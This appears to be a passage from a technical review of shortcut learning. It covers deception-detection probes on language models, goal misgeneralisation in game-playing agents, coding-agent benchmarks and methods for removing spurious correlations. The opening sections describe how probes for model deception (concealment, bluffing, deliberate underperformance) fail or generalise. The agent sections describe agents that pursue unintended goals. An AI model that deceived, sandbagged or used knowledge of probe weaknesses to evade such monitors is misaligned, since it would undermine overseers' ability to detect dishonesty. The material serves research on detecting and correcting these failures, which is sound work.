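Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue instead that the probes fail because deception is not a single thing. They trained probes on the same facts placed after paired honest and deceptive system prompts, and varied the prompts to target 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluff and evasion. They left out the last five words or word pieces of each fact so that the probes would learn the effect of the prompt rather than whether the fact was true. Across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of facts for 2.5%.

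On ten deception datasets, the standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset gave 0.797. The 0.797 is too optimistic for practical use because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its results on the same dataset. They therefore also generated new data for each of the 16 types. The probe matched to the type in advance beat the standard one for 12 types and ranked among the top three for eight, compared with about three expected by chance.

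Part of this advantage may come from separating truth from compliance. The standard probe did worst, at 0.374, on a dataset in which models are assigned roles that pressure them to lie about known facts. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, and the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. A probe that detects compliance would make this mistake, because the truthful answer goes against the assigned role. A probe trained on prompts about overt lies classifies the answer correctly.

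Both explanations can be right. Von Klinski and colleagues tested false statements, but some of the ten datasets involve concealment or deliberate underperformance, which need not include a false statement. Running their new probe on those datasets would show how much of the matched probes' advantage remains once the training data separate truth from compliance.

### Choosing which activations a probe may use

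Restricting what a probe can read can also improve it. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception, all with Llama 3.1 8B. They split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training examples vary most. A language model read the examples at both ends of each of the top 100 components and rated how well the contrast between them would carry over to new settings. The new probe used only the 19 highest-rated components.

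On reports that concealed insider trading, AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.881. A search that used labelled examples from the new setting reached 0.929, so the method closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and that search. On deliberate underperformance, AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, which closed 25% of the corresponding gap. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations, which suggests that the probe had learned features specific to role-play from its training data. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) restricted probes to directions that separate honest from deceptive characters. This improved transfer between many pairs of datasets but sometimes lowered scores on the training dataset.

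### Separating a property from its companions

These results support including training examples that have the intended property without the features that usually accompany it, and examples that have those features without the property. For a lie detector, these are true answers that break the instructions and false answers that follow them. Adding both kinds to the earlier example changes the smallest weights that give every example a margin of 1. The weight on truth rises from 0.2 to 1 and the weight on compliance falls from 0.4 to 0, so the probe ignores compliance.

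Adding more facts about whales or cities would not have this effect, because truth and compliance would still coincide in every example. The rule does not require a perfect balance either, since the new probe's training data contained twice as many ordinary statements as examples with an instruction to answer wrongly.

Test data need the same separation, and they should include cases that a detector should not flag. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two earlier deception probes on honest uses of false or deceptive sentences, such as sarcasm, an actor rehearsing a line and a translation. The probes often flagged these as deceptive. A researcher who claims that a probe detects an intention to deceive should therefore report its false alarms on such cases. The researcher should also leave at least one known companion out of the training design, to test how the probe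 handles a cue that its training did not address.

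## Do agents learn the task or the training environment?

A classifier gives one answer per input, but an agent takes a series of actions, and each action affects the inputs it gets next. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a number called the reward, which depends on what happens. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward.

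Suppose a game gives 10 points for touching a coin, and the coin always stands at the right-hand end of the level. Let R be the rule "10 points for touching the coin" and R′ the rule "10 points for reaching the end". In this environment both rules give the same points in every game, so for any policy π

E[total R under π] = E[total R′ under π]

Training would therefore be the same under either rule, and more practice on such levels can't separate the two goals. The agent's inductive bias determines which one it pursues when the coin is somewhere else.

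### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball past each other. Neural agents easily beat the built-in opponent of the Atari version, and nobody had reported anything wrong with how they did it. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found the fault by building agents whose decisions people can read. These agents work in three steps:

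1. List the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size.
2. Calculate relations between the objects, such as distance and speed.
3. Choose an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these relations.

The tree for Pong moved the agent's paddle according to its vertical distance from the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more dependable cue.

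Ordinary neural agents had a similar habit, but their attribution maps didn't reveal it. The maps marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a sensible player. They may have been accurate, because an agent can respond to all three objects, but a map can't show that the agent is using the opponent's paddle as a proxy for the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues exposed the rule by altering the opponent. In one version of the game, the opponent was invisible but still played, and both the neural and the readable agents fell to the level of random play. In the "lazy enemy" version, the opponent stayed still while the ball travelled towards the agent. This test is cleaner because every object remained visible and only the link between the ball and the opponent's paddle was missing.

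The researchers then deleted the opponent from the readable agent's list of objects and retrained it. It scored 17.5 on the normal game, compared with 17.2 with the opponent on the list, and it could also play when the opponent was invisible. The shortcut had therefore given it no advantage in training.

### Why easier games make a better test

When an agent fails at a harder version of its game, it may fail only because the game is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore made games easier in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. If people play the changed game as well as before or better, added difficulty probably doesn't explain an agent's failure.

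Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so the researchers create the variations by changing values in the emulated console's memory while a game runs. They tested trained agents on 32 variations of 17 games, according to the paper's full list, although the paper gives the number of variations as 30 in one place.

For 15 games, people also played one variation each. Of the 160 participants, 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. (One passage gives the number as 134.) Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. The table shows scores before and after the change for these people and for two of the six types of neural agent, PPO and IMPALA:

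| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (cross a road): all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong: lazy enemy | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: enemies disabled | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

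To compare games with different scales, the researchers calculate

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

where M and M′ are the player's scores on the original and the variation, and R and R′ are the scores of random play. Random play in Pong scores −20.6 on both versions. PPO's lead over it therefore shrank from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of −85%, while people's lead grew from 5.4 to 8.4, or by 55%.

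People improved on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA was the most robust of the neural agents, but it still lost more than half its performance on ten games. The decision-tree agents from the Pong study lost less than 30% on nine games. New colours barely affected agents that receive a list of objects, but most gameplay changes still reduced their performance.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Their evidence is weaker than the table suggests, partly because they chose the 15 variations knowing that most agents did worse on them. Other simplifications helped agents. For example, three of the six neural agents at least tripled their scores when the flying enemies in StarGunner stood still. In Freeway, a second variation that stops all the cars, "stop all cars edge", reversed the result, with PPO scoring 39 and IMPALA 11. The two agents evidently had different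 weaknesses, and neither failed whenever the road was made easier.

The human comparison also has limits. All the participants played the variation last, so extra practice may explain some of the improvement. A control group that played the original twice would have shown how much. In Boxing, the participants did no better than random play on either version, so their scores had little room to fall.

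A drop in score also doesn't prove that an agent learned a shortcut. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother trying to reach her captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues had found that punching monkeys earns more points than climbing up to rescue it. Their agents therefore tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch. If the HackAtari agents learned the same habit, a score of zero without monkeys would follow from a badly chosen reward, because the agents would have learned the behavior it encouraged.

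### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal when the reward is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

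The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than the intended goal. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability failure instead. The distinction matters because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that stops working.

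A computer generated every CoinRun level, so the agent trained on many different layouts. It learned to handle obstacles from this variety, but the coin was always at the end of the level. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often. Varied simulators can therefore reduce this failure, but only if they vary the relevant cue.

The agent might have learned to go right or to head for the wall. To find out which, the researchers made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

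Training had also used a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The critic had therefore learned to associate the wall with reward, while the policy trained with its help had learned to go right.

Other experiments separated different pairs of cues. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. That is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, which the training had left open. In another game, an agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening the chests. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests.

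Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for whether an agent's behaviour is directed at a goal. For an observed path τ, it compares two probabilities:

- p_agt(τ), the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals
- p_dev(τ), the probability of the path if the agent is following some fixed rule without a goal, averaged over possible rules

Goal misgeneralisation means that an agent earns low reward but its path τ is more probable for a goal-directed agent, p_agt(τ), than for a system that isn't goal-directed, p_dev(τ). In a small grid, a test comparing the two gave a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 7% for a path where the agent got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

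### The same failure without reinforcement learning

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to any model that learns from correct feedback. It defines a "goal" as a task that the model's behaviour performs well, so the term does not imply that the model wants anything or represents a goal internally. The paper adds the condition that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting.

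One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that took a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe the negative rewards it was collecting. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. This was a capability failure, and it did much less harm to the agent's score.

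Their language-model example involves no reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknown values. In each, the model asked the user for both values before calculating. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was and then gave the right answer. The researchers had instructed it to answer once all the values were known, but every example had included questions.

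In another experiment, agents in a grid game collected apples for reward and picked up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step games, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters had gone. An agent trained directly on 200-step games collected more apples, so the longer game was learnable and the first agent's problem came from its training. A control like this second agent would have been useful for HackAtari.

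### Coding agents and incomplete requests

Coding agents are language models that search code, edit files and run commands. The best-known benchmarks for them, the SWE-bench family, use problem reports from public software projects and run the project's own tests on each solution. These reports are much more complete than ordinary requests. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared them with 718 requests from real coding sessions. In 88% of the real requests, users stated only the problem, sometimes with minor context such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark reports were that sparse.

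The researchers rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match real requests, without changing the software or the correct solution. Each model attempted every task three times in both forms:

| Model | Solved, original report | Solved, realistic request | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
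| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

All seven models solved fewer tasks, with an average drop of 6.4 points. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second in the ranking.

These drops could mean that models relied on the tidy, formal style of benchmark reports. To test this, the researchers changed only the style of the reports and kept all the information. Across four models, the average score stayed the same for bug fixes and fell by 1.8 points for feature requests. None of the individual changes in score was statistically significant.

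They then removed one kind of information at a time. For bug fixes, removing background details, the software environment and the steps to reproduce the fault lowered scores by only 1.8 points in total. Removing the description of how the software should behave lowered scores by another 8.0 points, a significant drop for all four models. For new features, removing the reason for the request lowered scores by 3.4 points, though the drop was clear for only one model.

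Missing information therefore explains most of the drop for bug fixes. If a user writes only that a program crashes on an empty file, no agent, however skilled, can be sure whether the project's tests require an error message or an empty result. An agent in real use could ask the user, but this experiment allowed no questions. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test the leading models of the time, which may be better at inferring what a user wants.

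### Telling the causes apart

A lower score in a new setting can come from a learned shortcut, from missing information or from a harder task. Each calls for a different remedy, and three tests together can separate them:

| Test | If the cause is a shortcut | If information is missing | If the task is harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the suspected cue and keep the task the same | Behaviour follows the cue | Little change | Little change |
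| Add the missing fact and change nothing else | Little change | Score recovers | Little change |
| Train a new agent on the changed version | New agent does well | New agent also does badly | New agent also does badly |

The most convincing evidence that an agent relies on a shortcut is behaviour that follows the cue in a direction predicted beforehand. The agent that followed its misleading partner and the one that ran past the coin both did this. A sharper test in Pong would be to hold the opponent at the top of the screen while the ball heads for the bottom. An agent that relies on the opponent should move up.

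Training a new agent is impractical for a large language model, but skilled people can take the new agent's place if they receive exactly the same request. If they also fail, the request may be incomplete or the task may be too hard. Researchers can tell which by adding the missing fact and checking whether people then succeed.

A drop in score can have several causes at once. On the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, people lost 37% of their lead over random play and PPO lost 98%. The new maze may be somewhat harder, or the human players may have been tired, as Blüml and colleagues suggest. Training a new PPO agent on that maze would show how much of the 98% loss comes from the maze itself and how much from training on a different one.

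## Can reliance on a known artefact be removed?

Developers can try to stop a model from using a known artefact. Some researchers think this takes a special training objective, such as Group DRO or invariant risk minimisation. Others find that ordinary training does about as well when every method gets the same network, data and amount of tuning.

### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for training a model on several data sources so that it does well on a new one. They had tested these methods on different networks and chosen the settings in different ways, so nobody could compare the results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, and used it in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) to compare ordinary training with eight alternatives. The test had seven image datasets, each from several sources, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons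 and sketches. They held back one source for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random choices of settings for every method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the best alternative averaged 67.2%. Invariant risk minimisation reached 66.0%, and Group DRO, with the sources as its groups, reached 65.5%. On four datasets, ordinary training beat the best results in earlier papers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this was because they used a larger network, varied the training pictures more, tuned the settings carefully and, on one dataset, used more of the data. Many specialised methods had probably looked good because their inventors compared them with a weak version of ordinary training.

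The results also depended on how the researchers chose settings. In one dataset of coloured digits, the link between colour and label changes from source to source. When the researchers chose settings by accuracy on held-out pictures from the training sources, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used pictures from the test source instead, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. Invariant risk minimisation could therefore help, but a developer without data from the new source would not have found the right settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

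DomainBed is weaker evidence about known artefacts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues later argued that on most benchmarks of this kind, a model scores little better when it stops using a shortcut. Developers who know the artefact can also use a method that targets it directly, which none of the nine methods did.

### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may also have learned the right features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on the birds with pasted backgrounds, then tested them on pictures with backgrounds and on birds against plain grey. When the background matched the bird in every training picture, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the pictures with backgrounds but 94% on the grey ones. A network trained only on grey pictures scored 95.5%, so the network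 trained with matching backgrounds had learned nearly as much about birds.

The fault may therefore be mostly in the last layer, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the earlier layers give b = 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and g = 1 for water and −1 for land. If the last layer calculates b + 2g, a waterbird on land gets 1 − 2 = −1, and the network calls it a landbird. Reducing the weight on g to zero corrects the mistake. Deep feature reweighting does this by retraining only the last layer, on a small set in which all combinations of bird and background are equally common.

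Retraining the last layer works only if the right features survive to that layer. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiments of Shah and colleagues with a simple digit above a harder picture. Even when a network relied entirely on the digit, a new classifier could often identify the lower picture from the network's activations. It couldn't do so reliably when the lower picture was a photograph of a car or truck and the digit had predicted the label perfectly in training. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, also report that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer. They retrained the classifier on selected features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

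### Projecting out the artefact

Developers can also remove the artefact's direction from a network's activations. To find this direction, they take images of a single class and subtract the average activations of those without the artefact from the average of those with it. Using a single class keeps the difference between sick and healthy patients out of the result. Let v be the direction, scaled to length 1, and z the average activations of images without the artefact. The method, called P-ClArC, replaces an image's activations a with

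a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

Every image then has the same amount of v, so later layers can't use it to tell images apart. For example, if v = (0, 1) and z = (2, 1), an X-ray's a changes from (3, 5) to (3, 1), with the first number unchanged.

The projection weakens features that matter if the artefact's direction is not at right angles to them. Suppose the artefact's direction is v = (0.6, 0.8) and disease adds (1, 0) to the activations. After the projection, disease adds only (0.64, −0.48), which is 20% shorter. A related method, RR-ClArC, adds a penalty to the training loss instead of projecting the activations. The penalty is λ(∇f·v)², where ∇f is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the activations. It is zero when a small step along v no longer changes the output.

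### Adding edited examples

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) changes the training data. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, describe these steps:

1. An image generator makes small, realistic changes to a training image until the model changes its answer.
2. A teacher, such as a doctor, judges whether the correct answer has changed too.
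3. If it has, the edited image gets the new label. If not, it keeps the old one.
4. The model trains on the original and edited images together.

Suppose a detector calls an X-ray healthy but changes its answer to "pneumonia" when an image generator adds a metal token. A doctor, acting as the teacher, sees that the lungs are still healthy, so the edited X-ray is added to the training data with the label "healthy". Enough images like this remove the correlation between token and disease. The method doesn't require labels for which training images contain the artefact, and it can work even if the original data contain no exceptions to the correlation. But the generator has to produce believable images, and the teacher has to judge them correctly.

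### A comparison with very few exceptions

Delzer and Bender compared five methods in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026). They wanted conditions like those in medicine, where data are scarce and the validation images, used to choose settings, contain the same artefact as the training images.

The experiments used two versions of each of four datasets, with 800 training and 200 validation images per version. In the symmetric versions, the artefact matched the label in 98% of the images in each class, so each of the two rare combinations of artefact and label had eight training and two validation images. In the asymmetric versions, the artefact appeared in half of one class and 2% of the other, so only one combination was rare. In a fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, a follicle's size was naturally correlated with its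 stage of growth.

The researchers first trained an ordinary network on each version, then tried to correct it. The table shows test accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and artefact, when the methods that needed to know each image's combination received the true labels:

| Task (artefact) | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | Projection | Penalty | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
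| Brightness of a square, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling (watermark), symmetric | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (gender), symmetric | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour (hospital's colour cast), symmetric | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Tumour (hospital's colour cast), asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
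| Follicle stage (size) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |
| Average of all nine versions | 64.7% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 78.9% | 84.1% |

CFKD came first on six of the nine versions and second on two. This was not an independent test, because both researchers had helped to develop CFKD. Bender was the first author of the 2023 paper, and both worked on a later one, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025).

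The comparison also gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. Instead of a human teacher, Delzer and Bender used a network trained on a version of the data without the correlation. This network judged four edited images for every training and validation image, or about 4,000 per version. A hospital that had such a network would hardly need to correct the biased one. The result shows what CFKD can do with a good teacher, but in practice the teacher would have to be a doctor with time to judge thousands of images.

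Deep feature reweighting had a clear disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining the last layer on images the network has not seen, but the researchers used 32 of the original training images so that every method had the same data. The network usually classified all 32 correctly already, so the loss was close to zero and retraining changed little. On the follicles, the method had 372 images, some of which the network still misclassified, and it came second. Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, but here it had to correct one that had already memorised the rare cases.

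All the methods except CFKD require labels showing which training images contain the artefact. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the test with labels from SpRAy, which groups images by what the network used. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine versions. In the smiling task, only 20% of the images that SpRAy put in one rare group belonged there. On some tissue images, it picked out a black bar instead of the hospital's colour cast. Wrong labels could make a correction harmful. On the follicles, the penalty method's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, lower than the uncorrected network's.

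### Choosing settings with two rare cases

A model's measured accuracy on a rare combination can only be 0%, 50% or 100% when there are two validation images of it. The symmetric versions have four such images in all. A poorly corrected model that is right on 30% of rare cases has a 0.8% chance (0.3⁴) of getting all four right. But if a developer tries 100 settings that each produce such a model, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one model gets all four right is about 56%. A much better model, right on 90% of rare cases, still has a 34% chance of missing at least one of the four, so the developer may choose the worse model.

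A method with many settings has more chances of a lucky score, although results from real settings aren't independent. The projection method could be applied at 13 places in the network, using images from either of two classes and either of two ways to calculate the direction, which makes at least 52 combinations. In the asymmetric hair-colour task, an early layer had the best validation accuracy, but a later one did best on the test. Even on the follicles, where rare cases were less scarce, the chosen setting scored 76.6%, but calculating the direction the other way would have given 81.1%.

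CFKD avoided this problem because the researchers chose how long to train based on how often the teacher agreed that an edit had changed the correct answer. But it still failed in the asymmetric tumour task, where average accuracy did not improve and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, partly because only an expert can judge whether an edited tissue image is realistic.

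### Rebalancing larger datasets

Rebalancing, a simple remedy, can be enough when there are more exceptions to learn from. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs, using X-rays selected so that the diagnosis matched the patient's sex in 95% of cases. The X-rays came from a pool of about 100,000, so there were probably far more exceptions than the eight per combination in the smaller study. They rebalanced the data by showing the networks the rare combinations more often during training.

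They also tested methods that split a network's features into two parts, one for the disease and one for the artefact, and penalise any statistical dependence between them. One of these measures dependence by distance correlation, which is zero only if the two parts are independent. The table shows the AUC when the researchers reversed the correlation in the test data:

| Training | Chest X-rays (sex) | Eye scans (artificial filter) |
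|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Splitting with distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.98 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone produced almost all of the improvement. Rebalancing is ordinary training on a different mix of examples, so this result supports researchers who doubt that special objectives are necessary. On the eye scans, combining rebalancing with the split gave a higher average and much less variable results. Adding the split also removed more information about the artefact. A simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the disease features 67% of the time after rebalancing alone, compared with 54% after rebalancing and the split together.

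Rebalancing requires a label for the artefact, and the study tested only one known artefact per dataset. Müller and Berens warn that a model may switch to another shortcut when it can no longer rely on the first.

### Classifiers that model the whole input

A generative classifier needs no labels for the artefact. An ordinary classifier learns P(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input, whereas a generative one learns P(x|y), how likely the input would be if each answer were correct. It then chooses the answer with the largest P(x|y)P(y). If the background of an animal photo is enough to give the right answer, an ordinary classifier can stop learning much from that photo. A generative classifier has to learn about the animal as well, because it models the whole picture.

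*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) uses diffusion models to classify pictures. These models learn to remove noise from a picture, given its class. The method adds noise to a picture and picks the class that lets the model estimate that noise most accurately. For text, a small language model is given a class label and then predicts the words.

The table compares this approach with ordinary training and the best of three other methods. The last three columns show accuracy under harder conditions, which are the worst group, a new hospital or, for the satellite pictures, the worst region in later years.

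| Data | Ordinary, familiar data | Generative, familiar data | Ordinary, harder | Best other, harder | Generative, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on backgrounds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue images | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite pictures | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Online comments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

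The generative classifiers did best on all five harder tests, although their lead on hair colour was tiny and they lost 11 points on familiar comments. The researchers chose all settings by accuracy on familiar data, so the result did not depend on knowing the shift in advance. To check whether learning to predict text helps in general, they also trained a model to predict the comments without their labels, and then to classify them. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, about the same as the 35.7% of a matching ordinary classifier.

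The comparison left out some strong competitors. Deep feature reweighting received no labels for the artefact, so it could only balance the classes, and all the classifiers started from random weights. The ordinary network that Kirichenko and colleagues had first trained on ImageNet reached 73.8% on the worst group of birds, not far below the generative classifier's 79.4%. The generative method also takes a lot of computation to run, since choosing between two classes took 200 passes through the network for each picture.

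A classifier that models the whole input can still rely on the wrong cue. In the cow and camel example, the background is the more reliable cue in training, so even a perfect generative classifier would classify by background when background and shape conflict. Similarly, Li and colleagues found in simulated data that their generative method didn't rely on the shortcut when the intended feature was very reliable, but did worse than the ordinary method when that feature was noisy.

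### Testing at a new hospital

To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to test finished models at a hospital whose data nobody had used to design the methods, choose their settings or decide which results to publish. For each method, they should decide in advance how to choose the settings, and submit one model. They should also test ordinary training, with and without rebalancing, using the same network and amount of tuning as the other methods.

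Each method should also get the same amount of expert help. A doctor could spend the same 20 hours marking which X-rays show the artefact, judging edited images, or finding and labelling more of the rare cases. If ordinary training with those additional cases works as well as the other methods, hospitals have little reason to use anything more complicated.

At the new hospital, the artefact must be unrelated to the disease or linked to it in the opposite way. Otherwise a model that still relies on the artefact could score highest. The test needs enough patients in each combination of disease and artefact, since small differences in accuracy take hundreds of cases to detect. Researchers should repeat the test at several hospitals, because a method may do well at one hospital for reasons unrelated to the artefact.
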